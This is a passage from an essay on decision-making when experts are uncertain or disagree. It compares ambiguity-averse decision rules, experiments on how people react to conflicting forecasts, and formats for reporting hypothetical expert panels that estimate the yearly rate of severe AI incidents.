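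She therefore needs a reason to treat her weights on experts differently from an expert's weights on rates. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest one. A decision maker may guess that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but she knows this guess is much less well founded than the 20% chance in a fair lottery, so she acts more cautiously on it. This reasoning supports treating the panels differently if Panel A's experts have good evidence for their equal weights. If they gave each rate one-fifth only because they had no reason to prefer any, their weights are as poorly founded as hers.

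A later paper, *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022), makes the comparison with a lottery more precise. It studies a special case of the model in which the decision maker believes that data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. A yearly rate of incidents could fit this description, given a long enough record, but the probability of human extinction could not.

### Separate attitudes to vagueness and conflict

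The choice between experts and rates matters less in a model that handles both. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, imagine a company that asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy before it invests in a ski resort. Consider three possible pairs of answers:

- Both experts say 1/2.
- One says 1/4 and the other says 3/4.
- Both say "somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4".

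Averaging makes the first two pairs look the same. An envelope makes the last two look the same.

Gajdos and Vergnaud give the decision maker separate attitudes to imprecision and conflict. In the simplest version of their model, θ measures her aversion to imprecision and α measures her aversion to conflict, and both run from 0 to 1. She first shrinks each expert's range towards its midpoint, keeping a fraction θ of its width, and evaluates the investment at the worst point that remains. She then combines the two evaluations, giving the less favourable one a weight of (1 + α)/2.

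The company acts as if the frequency of snowy winters were 1/2 − α/4 when the experts conflict and 1/2 − θ/4 when they agree on a range. With α = 0.6 and θ = 0.2, the frequencies are 35% and 45%, so conflict deters the company more than an agreed range does. If α and θ are equal, the company is indifferent between the two cases.

The same calculation works for the safeguard. Suppose a panel has two experts, one certain of 0.004% and the other of 2.5%. With α = 0.6, the safeguard is worth 2.0%. If both experts instead give "0.004% to 2.5%" as an unweighted range, it is worth 1.5% with θ = 0.2. The worst-case rule sets α and θ to 1, so the safeguard is worth 2.5% in both cases.

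A combined range isn't enough for someone who minds conflict between experts more than imprecision. If one expert says winters will never be snowy and the other says they always will, the company with these attitudes acts as if 20% of winters will be snowy. If both experts instead give the widest possible range, 0 to 100%, it acts as if 40% will be. No shared range would therefore deter the company as much as the conflict does. A research team that turned the conflict into a range before reporting it would leave out the disagreement, which this company needs to know about.

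The model shows that a decision maker can treat expert uncertainty and expert disagreement differently without being inconsistent, but not that they should, because α and θ are matters of taste. A few experiments suggest that people tend to dislike disagreement more than uncertainty, but a public agency would need a better reason than that to spend billions of dollars more on Panel B's risk than on Panel A's.

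### An application to climate policy

*Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013) applies the smooth model to a real disagreement among published studies, which give conflicting probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Each study's estimate is itself uncertain, as are the estimates of the experts in Panel C.

Millner and colleagues object to averaging the studies because they use different climate models, statistical methods and data, and aren't independent of each other. Researchers also can't rank the studies by how well they fit the historical record, because the studies already used that record to produce their estimates. Any weights would therefore be largely subjective. An average would mix these weights with the better-founded probabilities inside each study, and a policymaker could no longer tell the two apart.

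In their model, an ambiguity-averse policymaker acts as if she had shifted weight towards the studies that predict the worst outcomes. Each study's adjusted weight is proportional to its original weight multiplied by the slope of φ at its expected outcome. For Panel B and the squaring rule, the slope is proportional to the expected loss, so before buying any protection, the decision maker acts as if the expert at 2.5% had 80% of the weight. Bayes' rule would give her the same weights after an actual incident.

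Millner and colleagues then compare cutting greenhouse gas emissions with business as usual in DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Ambiguity aversion makes the cuts more valuable, but only slightly if damage rises slowly with temperature. If damage rises steeply at high temperatures, ambiguity aversion affects the value of the cuts about as much as the risk aversion parameter does, which economists have debated much more.

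However, ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour more protection. An earlier version, *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010), notes that it can lead to more or less abatement depending on the details of the model. It can favour less protection when experts disagree about the remedy. Suppose all experts put the risk at 0.625%, and a different safeguard costs 0.3%. Half of them think it removes the risk, and the other half think it does nothing. With the safeguard, the expected loss including its cost is 0.3% according to the first half and 0.925% according to the second. The average is about 0.61%, slightly lower than the 0.625% expected without the safeguard. But the square root of the average square is 0.69%, which is higher than 0.625%, so a decision maker who uses the squaring rule refuses the safeguard.

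This case may be common in AI policy, where experts often disagree about both how large a risk is and whether a proposed rule would reduce it.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

Friedman and Zeckhauser regard ambiguity aversion as a mistake. Someone who pays extra to bet on red from the urn with a known 50/50 mix seems to think red is less than 50% likely in the urn with the unknown mix. If she would also pay extra to bet on black, she seems to think black is less than 50% likely there too, but red and black can't both be less than 50% likely.

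They also object that caution can move a probability in either direction. A cautious person lowers the probability of a good event, such as having found bin Laden, and raises the probability of a bad one, such as a terrorist attack. They think she should leave the probability unchanged and express her caution in how she values the outcomes. A decision maker who finds an AI catastrophe especially terrible can assign it a larger loss, but that raises the value of the safeguard equally for Panels A and B.

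Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attack the idea through what happens when new information arrives. They use an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. One ball comes out, and a correct bet pays $10. Someone who follows the worst-case rule values the possible bets as follows:

| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Value |
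|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Red | 0 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

She prefers black to red, but prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Suppose she holds "red or yellow", learns that the ball isn't yellow, and is allowed to switch from red to black. She switches because the chance of black is now at least 1/3, while the chance of red could be zero. Her overall payoffs are then the same as for "black or yellow", the bet she liked less at the start. If she paid ten cents for the right to switch, she is ten cents worse off, whatever the color, than if she had taken "black or yellow" for free.

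If she foresees the switch, she may pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. If she instead forces herself to keep to her plan, her choice between red and black can depend on money she has already spent. Someone who paid earlier to have yellow included in her bet would stay with red, and someone who didn't pay would choose black, although they face the same choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people would find all these choices embarrassing on reflection, and say their critique also covers the smooth model.

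This is a serious problem for AI policy, where decisions recur and new information arrives constantly. A regulator would be hard to defend if its decision rule required it to avoid evidence about the risk.

Among the defenders, Millner and colleagues point out that people often keep to their choices in Ellsberg's experiments even after someone explains the inconsistency, which they tend not to do in another famous paradox of choice. They think the standard axioms needn't define rationality when information is incomplete or contradictory. Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), agrees with the critics that the existing models don't make these choices rational, but proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust options. The critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, acknowledge in *Rejoinder* (2009) that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs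 reasonable. The decision maker with Panel B's report has this difficulty, because she has no way to know that one-fifth is the right weight for each expert.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why ambiguity aversion feels sensible. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may have arranged the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets one doesn't understand. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. Experts, however, can manipulate their own estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that the 95% estimate for Abbottabad may have been chosen strategically to persuade Obama to act.

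Ambiguity-averse rules are especially vulnerable to exaggeration. If the Panel B expert at 2.5% says 5% instead, the safeguard's value rises by 0.5 points under the average, 1.1 under the squaring rule and 2.5 under the worst-case rule. The squaring and worst-case rules are therefore better suited to testing how much a decision depends on one expert than to making the decision.

### What more information is worth

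The argument for ignoring the distinction also assumes that the decision maker has to choose now. If she can do research first, she needs to know how much to spend on it and what to study.

Suppose the safeguard costs 0.3% and a perfect study would reveal the true rate. The decision maker gives each of the five rates a probability of one-fifth.

1. Without the study, she buys the safeguard, which costs her 0.3%.
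2. With the study, she buys it only if the rate is 0.5% or 2.5%. Otherwise she accepts an expected loss of 0.004%, 0.02% or 0.1%.
3. Her average cost with the study is (0.004 + 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.145%.
4. The study therefore saves her 0.155% on average, and she shouldn't pay more than that for it.

If the loss is $1 trillion, this ceiling is $1.55 billion. It is the same for both panels, because the calculation uses only the average distribution.

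Different research would help her with each panel. Panel A's experts have told her all they know, so testing them wouldn't help. She needs evidence about the world, but a record of incidents accumulates slowly. If no incident happens, a Panel A expert's probability takes 51 years to fall below 0.3%, and the record wouldn't change her decision before then. Better reporting of near misses, or experiments on the steps that lead to an incident, might give her useful evidence sooner.

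With Panel B, she can also investigate the experts. The next table shows the value of learning whether a given expert is right, assuming exactly one of the five is.

| Expert she tests | Her choice if the expert is right | Her choice if the expert is wrong | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | Refuse | Buy | 0.059% |
| 0.02% | Refuse | Buy | 0.056% |
| 0.1% | Refuse | Buy | 0.040% |
| 0.5% | Buy | Buy | 0 |
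| 2.5% | Buy | Refuse | 0.115% |

Testing whether the expert who estimated 2.5% is right gives the decision maker about three-quarters of the value of a perfect study. If that expert is wrong, the other four experts' rates average only 0.156%, which is too low for the safeguard to be worth buying. Testing the expert who estimated 0.5% has no value at this safeguard price because neither result would change her decision.

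A real test would be much less decisive. She might give the experts calibration questions, check the confidential reports or look for a question whose answer would divide the panel. If she halved the top expert's weight relative to each of the others because of the result, her probability would fall to 0.42%, and she would still buy the safeguard. That expert's weight would have to fall from 20% to about 6% before she decided not to buy it.

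The short-term accuracy check on superforecasters and domain experts did not justify such a large change. A decision maker could still find such tests worthwhile if they cost little, and they usually cost much less than a safeguard.

### Acting now or waiting

Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the present probability isn't enough when waiting is an option. They suggest that analysts also report an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move within a stated time. This is close to the philosophers' idea of resilience. Their example describes three situations that Obama might have faced in April 2011, all with a 70% probability that bin Laden was in the compound:

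| Possible estimates a month later | Chance of each |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80% | One-third each |
| 0%, 50% or 80% | 5%, 20% and 75% |
| 0%, 70% or 100% | 15%, 50% and 35% |

Each row averages 70%, as it must. Suppose Obama would have ordered the raid at any probability above 40%. In the first situation, waiting could not have changed his decision. Waiting would have stopped a pointless raid 5% of the time in the second and 15% in the third. He had to weigh that benefit against the danger that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

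For the AI safeguard, suppose a perfect study takes a month, and both the risk and the cost of the safeguard are spread evenly over the year. Buying protection for the whole year costs 0.3%. Going without protection for a month and then acting on the result costs 0.185% on average, not counting the study. Buying protection for the first month and then deciding costs 0.158%. So if she can buy the safeguard in short installments, she can wait for information without leaving the risk in place.

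The two panels also react differently to news. After an incident, a new survey of Panel A would show that its probability had risen to 2.08%. Panel B's average would stay at 0.625% because its experts are certain, so the decision maker would have to change the weights she gives them. If she did so by Bayes' rule, she would also arrive at 2.08%. An agency that only repeated the survey of Panel B each year and averaged the answers would miss the news.

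She also shouldn't wait for experts like those in Panel B to agree, unless they could settle their disagreement by sharing documents. The skeptics and the concerned group were still far apart after eight weeks of debate.

### Buying part of the safeguard

A decision maker who can't settle a disagreement may want to hedge. Suppose she can buy any fraction of the safeguard, which removes that fraction of the risk for that fraction of the cost. To minimize expected loss, she should still buy all or nothing, because each part of the safeguard removes the same amount of risk per dollar. At 0.9%, she buys none for either panel.

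Under the squaring rule, she again buys none for Panel A, but for Panel B she buys about 75% of the safeguard. This leaves her less exposed than buying none if the expert at 2.5% is right, and wastes less money than buying all of it if the others are. Even at a cost of 1.2%, where she would refuse the whole safeguard, she would buy about 44% of it. Klibanoff and colleagues describe ambiguity aversion as a preference for options that do reasonably well across the different probabilities, and hedging follows directly from that preference.

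Decision makers who reject ambiguity aversion can also have reasons to hedge. The first precautions are often the cheapest and most effective, so buying some but not all of the available protection can minimize expected loss. This reason applies equally to both panels.

### Answering to people who trust different experts

So far the decision maker has acted for herself, but a public agency acts for people who may each trust a different expert. Suppose the public consists of five equal groups, each believing a different member of the panel, and the safeguard costs 0.3%.

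With Panel A, every group wants the safeguard because its expert puts the risk at 0.625%. With Panel B, only the groups that trust the experts at 0.5% and 2.5% want it. A referendum would reject it by three to two, even though the experts' average estimate is high enough to justify buying it. All five groups would want it only if it cost less than 0.004%.

An agency that buys the safeguard on Panel A's advice can tell each group that the group's own expert supports the purchase. If it buys the safeguard on Panel B's advice, it has to tell three groups that it has overruled the experts they trust, and explain why. This difference matters in practice even to an agency that decides by expected loss and thinks ambiguity aversion is irrational.

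Economists often start from the Pareto principle that society should prefer an option everyone prefers. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, adapt it to people whose beliefs are imprecise and differ, by counting a person's preference only if it holds across all the probabilities that person considers possible. At 0.3%, such a principle can't support the safeguard for Panel B, because three groups oppose it. The principle can't support the safeguard for Panel A either if the experts there give only unweighted ranges, because the safeguard would then be worth buying at only some of the rates each group considers possible.

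The groups can sometimes still agree if one pays more than its share. If an incident would harm all five groups equally, the group that trusts the expert whose estimate is 2.5% values its own protection at a fifth of that, or 0.5% of the total loss. It would therefore expect to gain even if it paid the safeguard's entire cost, which is 0.3% of the total loss. The other groups, which consider the safeguard overpriced, would get it for free. This works only if the most worried group can afford to pay and the safeguard has no harmful side effects for the others.

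## How readers react to the two, and how reports can show both

In Gajdos and Vergnaud's model, a company can dislike conflict between experts more than vagueness that the experts share. Several experiments have tested whether real people do too. They keep the lowest and highest values fixed and change only what each of two experts reports. Either both experts give the whole range, or one is sure of the lowest value and the other is sure of the highest, like the outermost members of Panel B.

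### Experiments that keep the range fixed

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people generally prefer two vague messages that agree over two messages that conflict. The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, participants split almost evenly, and they preferred the conflicting messages when a bad outcome was highly probable. AI risk reports concern bad outcomes, so Smithson's strongest result applies to them less directly than the others.

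Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries and found that they charge more when a probability is unclear. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran an experiment with 80 insurers in the United States. Each insurer named the lowest premium, before administrative costs, they would charge to cover a home against $100,000 of damage. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability of that damage.

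| Average premium for one year | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

(The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high premiums.)

Across all three hazards, the insurers charged 4.5% more under conflict than under an agreed range, and 2.7% more for a 20-year contract. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. For floods and hurricanes, they charged more under conflict, as the researchers had predicted, but those differences weren't statistically significant either. For fire, they charged about 8% less under conflict for a one-year contract and 29% less for a 20-year contract. These were the only significant differences between conflict and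 an agreed range, and they were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Premiums were 25% higher for an agreed range, and 30% higher for conflicting estimates, than for an agreed 1%. Cabantous and colleagues attribute these increases to ambiguity aversion, but an insurer who didn't dislike ambiguity would also charge 25% more if they used the arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1.25%. A second test subtracts the expected loss from each premium and still finds an increase, but it subtracts $1,125, while 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. The comparison between conflict and an agreed range is unaffected because the mean is the same for both.

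Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found a clear difference in the opposite direction. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose, with hypothetical money, between a sure loss and a gamble that might cost them €1,000, and adjusted the sure loss until the students found both about equally bad. That sure loss averaged €146 when two experts both put the probability of losing at 10%, €221 when both said "0 to 20%", and €102 when one said 0% and the other said 20%.

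Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who was certain that nothing would happen. In a second experiment, students in Rotterdam again judged an agreed range of 0 to 20% to be worse than conflicting estimates. The researchers also asked these students how probable the loss was. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, only one point above the midpoint, so the direct evidence that students gave certain experts extra weight is weak. If the explanation is right, a skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at practically zero may influence readers more than a colleague who admits some doubt, and experts who want influence have a reason to sound certain.

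The experiment closest to a scientific report used forecasts of sea-level rise. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, told 130 students about ports in southern California and showed them three pairs of forecasts for the next 50 years:

- one expert says 10 inches and the other says 40
- both say 10 to 40 inches
- one says 10 to 25 inches and the other says 25 to 40

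The students' best estimates were about the same for all three pairs, but their confidence differed. They were most confident when the experts agreed on the wide range and least confident when the experts gave conflicting single numbers. Each student could also bet on their estimate and insure the bet. When the experts conflicted, 9% bid enough to be sure of getting insurance, compared with 5% when the experts agreed.

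In a follow-up with 937 online participants, people were again most confident when the experts agreed on a range, but their insurance choices no longer differed significantly. Their best estimates were now below the middle of the experts' forecasts, and further below it when the experts conflicted. Readers of conflicting forecasts may therefore expect less harm, although the insurers' prices for floods and hurricanes were weak evidence of the opposite.

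### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how confident the experts sounded, as well as in their participants. In the insurers' conflict scenario, the firms were in "strong disagreement" and each "confidently" gave its number. In the agreed-range scenario, both firms admitted that a precise estimate was difficult. The insurers may have reacted to those words as well as to the numbers. In the Paris experiment, the experts were confident in every scenario, but some claimed complete certainty, which neither firm in the insurers' experiment did.

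People's reactions also depend on which options they compare. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small sure gain and a larger uncertain one. They treated the uncertain gain the same whether two sources conflicted about its probability or the probability was a vague range. But when they chose directly between these two kinds of uncertain gain, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting sources. A poster by Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describes a similar design, with a sure $5, uncertain prizes of up to $120, and pairs of estimates such as 25% and 75%.

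A reader of an AI risk report usually sees only one version of it and compares a safeguard with no safeguard. This is more like choosing between a gamble and a sure gain than choosing between two gambles, so readers might not show a strong aversion to disagreement among experts. There is only weak and inconsistent evidence, at least for losses, that people act differently when a range is wide because experts disagree than when it is wide because each expert is uncertain. There is better evidence that disagreement makes people trust the experts less.

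### Trust in experts who disagree

Smithson's participants found conflicting sources less credible than vague ones, whether the outcome was good or bad. Smithson offers two explanations: disagreement makes readers suspect that a source is unreliable, and it forces them to disagree with at least one source. When sources are vague but agree, readers can accept what they say and tolerate the vagueness.

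Among the insurers, the loss of trust depended on the hazard:

| Insurers who considered both firms competent | Agreed 1% | Agreed range | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% |

Fire insurers have large records of past claims, so they expect two competent firms to reach the same number. Hurricane models rely on assumptions about the climate, and 52% of the insurers found something unusual about two firms agreeing on exactly 1%, compared with 32% when the firms agreed on a range. With fewer than 30 insurers in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Still, there are even fewer records of AI catastrophes than of hurricanes, so readers might reasonably be suspicious of a panel that agreed on exactly 0.1%.

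Readers also explain disagreement in different ways. According to earlier research that Benjamin and Budescu summarise, people who know little about a topic or are less comfortable with numbers tend to blame the experts' incompetence. More knowledgeable people suspect bias and conflicts of interest, and more numerate people attribute the disagreement to chance in the events themselves. If a report doesn't explain why experts disagree, readers have to come up with their own explanations.

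### What readers should conclude

How people react doesn't show how they should react. Someone who trusts two experts equally and cares only about expected loss should value the €1,000 gamble at €100 in all three Paris scenarios. The students came closest to that under conflict, but if they did so by favouring the expert who was certain, their reasoning was poor. Certainty deserves extra weight only if experts who are certain are right more often, and experts' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy.

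Some distrust of conflicting experts is justified. If one firm is sure of 0.5% and another is sure of 2%, at least one of them is wrong and too confident. The same is true of at least four members of Panel B. Panel C's experts also favour different rates, but each gives every rate at least a 10% chance, so their answers don't show that any of them is overconfident. A report that printed only their medians would leave out this uncertainty and make the experts seem less credible.

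A research team might be tempted to do the reverse with Panel B and replace the conflict with "experts estimate 0.004% to 2.5%". The experiments suggest that readers would then trust the panel more, but that trust would be misplaced because the experts don't agree on that range.

### One interval for each expert

A report can show both kinds of width most directly by drawing a line for each expert on a shared axis. The length of a line shows that expert's own uncertainty, and the distances between the experts' medians show their disagreement. The table below works as such a chart. Its columns form a logarithmic axis, which keeps the lowest rates from bunching up near zero. A dot marks an expert's median, and the dashes mark the rest of the middle half of her belief.

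| | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, every expert | | — | ● | — | |
| Panel C, expert 1 | ● | — | — | | |
| Panel C, expert 2 | | ● | — | | |
| Panel C, expert 3 | | | ● | | |
| Panel C, expert 4 | | | — | ● | |
| Panel C, expert 5 | | | — | — | ● |

Panel B would have the same diagonal of dots as Panel C, without any dashes.

The chart needs more than one interval per expert. Expert 3 in Panel C appears as a single dot and so looks certain, although she gives the other four rates a combined probability of 40%. With 90% intervals, every line in Panels A and C would cover the whole axis, and only the dots would distinguish the two panels. The chart could show both intervals, with a thick line for the middle half and a thin one for the 90% interval.

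The choice of interval probably also affects whether readers see a conflict. In their follow-up, Benjamin and Budescu tested 30 pairs of ranges that differed in how they overlapped. Participants rated pairs that partly overlapped, or in which one range lay inside the other, much like full agreement. They rated pairs that only touched, or had a gap between them, much like conflict. The middle-half ranges of experts 1 and 5 touch only at 0.1%, but their 90% ranges are identical, so readers could see conflict in a chart of the middle-half ranges and agreement in a chart of the 90% ranges.

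The students who saw ranges that touched, "10 to 25" and "25 to 40", also gave a range about a third narrower than the experts' combined range, perhaps because they focused on the point where the forecasts met. In Panel C's chart, the forecasts meet at 0.1%. A reader who took that as the panel's answer would have less than a sixth of the mean rate, 0.625%, so the chart should also show the mean.

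A panel of hundreds of experts would need a different layout. The chart could show each expert as a single point, with their median on the horizontal axis and the width of their interval on the vertical axis. Panel A would then be five points on top of each other, well above the bottom of the chart, and Panel B would be a row of points along the bottom.

### Pooled ranges and named forecasts

A report with little space can print the middle half of the pooled distribution and the share of the variance that comes from disagreement, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* does for its forecasts. Panels A, B and C have the same middle half, 0.02% to 0.5%, but disagreement accounts for 0%, 100% and 25% of their variance on the logarithmic scale, so this one extra number distinguishes them.

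Readers can't tell from that share whether a panel is spread out evenly or has one dissenter, which they would probably want to know. Suppose four experts have the same mean on the logarithmic scale and the fifth has a mean 17 times higher. If the experts' own uncertainty is as large as in Panel C, disagreement again makes up about 25% of the variance.

A report can also print each forecast with its author's name, so that readers can look up the author's record, employer and earlier statements. This background mattered in judging the estimates before the bin Laden raid. But names don't show how uncertain each author is, so each name needs a range next to it.

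| Format | Space | Anonymity | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval for each expert | A line for each expert | Partial, since colleagues may recognise an unusual view | Moderate, because many readers don't know logarithmic axes |
| Pooled range with share from disagreement | One line | Good for all but the smallest panels | Quick to read, but a share of variance needs an explanation |
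| Named forecasts with ranges | A line for each expert, plus a few words about each | None | Easy, though famous names may get too much attention |

Experts can give different answers when they aren't anonymous. An expert who works for an AI company may hesitate to put their name to a high estimate, and one who has campaigned for regulation may hesitate to do so with a low one. Aliases are a useful compromise because they let a reader follow one person's answers across questions without knowing who gave them. Rosenberg and colleagues used aliases such as Blake and Yael for their participants. A team can also add each expert's profession if the panel is large enough that this doesn't identify anyone.

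### Sentences that fit the wrong panel

Many reports have to summarise a panel in one sentence, but ordinary sentences about experts are often true of one kind of panel and false of another. In this table, an expert "expects" a rate if she thinks it more likely than not.

| Sentence | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each expert is unsure of the rate." | True | False | True |
| "The experts' best guesses differ." | False | True | True |
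| "Each expert thinks the rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 2.5%." | True | False | True |
| "One expert in five expects a rate of 2.5%." | False | True | True |
| "On average, the experts give a rate of 2.5% a probability of 20%." | True | True | True |

The vaguer "experts put the rate between 0.004% and 2.5%" could describe any of the three panels. A writer can avoid this ambiguity by saying whether a range belongs to each expert or to the group. "Each expert gives a range of" suits Panel A, "the experts' estimates run from" suits Panel B, and Panel C needs both phrases.

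The last two rows of the table show why "20% of experts expect it" doesn't mean "there is a 20% chance of it". The first is a count of people, and the second is an average of their probabilities. The two figures are equal in Panel B because its experts are certain. In Panel C they are equal only because of the numbers in the example. In Panel A, no expert expects a rate of 2.5%, but the average probability the experts give it is still 20%.

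The share of experts who expect an outcome can be far from the average probability they give it. Suppose 23 of 100 experts expect some outcome, and each of them gives it a 60% probability. If the other 77 give it 40%, the average is 44.6%. If they give it 1%, the average is 14.6%. In both cases, a headline could correctly report that 23% of experts expect the outcome, but a reader who took this to mean that experts give it a 23% chance on average would be wrong.

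### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake in presenting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its November 2025 announcement said the average expert thought "there is a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, and a 28% chance of the slow scenario.

The experts hadn't given those probabilities. The survey had asked them what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best matched the general level of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

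The expected vote share depends on how likely rapid progress is and on how the panel would vote in each case:

expected share for "rapid" = P × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − P) × (share if it isn't)

P is the expert's probability that "rapid" will be the best description. Suppose she thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it were the best description and 10% would choose it otherwise. If she expects 23% of the panel to choose it, P is about 19%. If she expects the panel to be more confused, with shares of 60% and 20%, the same 23% implies that P is only 7.5%. The expected vote share is guaranteed to equal P only if she expects the whole panel to recognise the right description.

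The answer therefore combines her own uncertainty about AI in 2030 with the disagreement she expects among panelists looking back from 2030. That disagreement could be considerable. In the comments on the post, one of the survey report's authors said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The post's author thought the same scenario was close to human-level AI and too advanced to be the lowest option.

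It is also unclear which number an expert should give. The post's author uses the example of an expert who thinks a volcano has a 49% chance of erupting by 2050, and who has to forecast what percentage of volcanologists will then say it has erupted. The most likely result is 0%, because the volcanologists will almost certainly all agree on whether it has erupted, and it is slightly more likely that it hasn't. But the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 49%. The survey's question was ambiguous in the same way as a request for a "best guess".

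The report author defended the question on the grounds that nobody can objectively measure which scenario fits best, so the survey compares forecasts with the panel's later verdict in order to reward accurate forecasters. The author also argued that the results could appear as probabilities if the text made clear that they concern the scenario that "best matches" reality. That qualification addresses the separate problem that the best match may still be a poor one, but it doesn't turn a vote share into a probability.

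By 2 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is harder to understand than "a 23% chance", but it describes the experts' answers.

Even a correct summary can mislead if it leaves out the wording of the survey question. The post's author also points to a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median date for human-level AI by 69 years. The report author replied that the two words don't obviously mean the same thing. Either way, readers need the exact wording to know what the date refers to.

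### A template for reporting a panel

The table below contains what a reader needs to tell the three panels apart, filled in for Panel C. Both the panel and the reasons in the last row are hypothetical. A developer could print such a table in a system card next to the usual short verdict.

| What to report | Panel C |
|---|---|
| What the team asked | "What is the yearly rate of a severe AI incident?" The question stated what death toll or damage counts as severe. Five experts each divided 100% of their belief among five rates, working alone. |
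| Each expert's range | Middle half of belief, with the median in brackets:<br>Expert 1: 0.004% to 0.1% (0.004%)<br>Expert 2: 0.02% to 0.1% (0.02%)<br>Expert 3: 0.1% only (0.1%)<br>Expert 4: 0.1% to 0.5% (0.5%)<br>Expert 5: 0.1% to 2.5% (2.5%)<br>All five 90% ranges are 0.004% to 2.5%. |
| Spread of central estimates | The medians run from 0.004% to 2.5%. The experts' probabilities of an incident next year run from 0.31% to 1.56%. |
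| Pooling rule and result | Average of the five distributions, with equal weights. The mean is 0.625% and the middle half is 0.02% to 0.5%. On a logarithmic scale, 25% of the variance comes from disagreement and 75% from the experts' own uncertainty. |
| Sampling interval | 0.004% to 2.5% for the median of the experts' medians (95%, bootstrapped). It shows how much that figure might change with other experts, not where the true rate lies. |
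| Main reasons for disagreement | Experts 4 and 5 have read confidential incident reports. The other three think that ten years without a severe incident show that safeguards work. |

For Panel A, the second row would give the same range and median five times, and the last row would be empty. For Panel B, each expert's range would be a single value.
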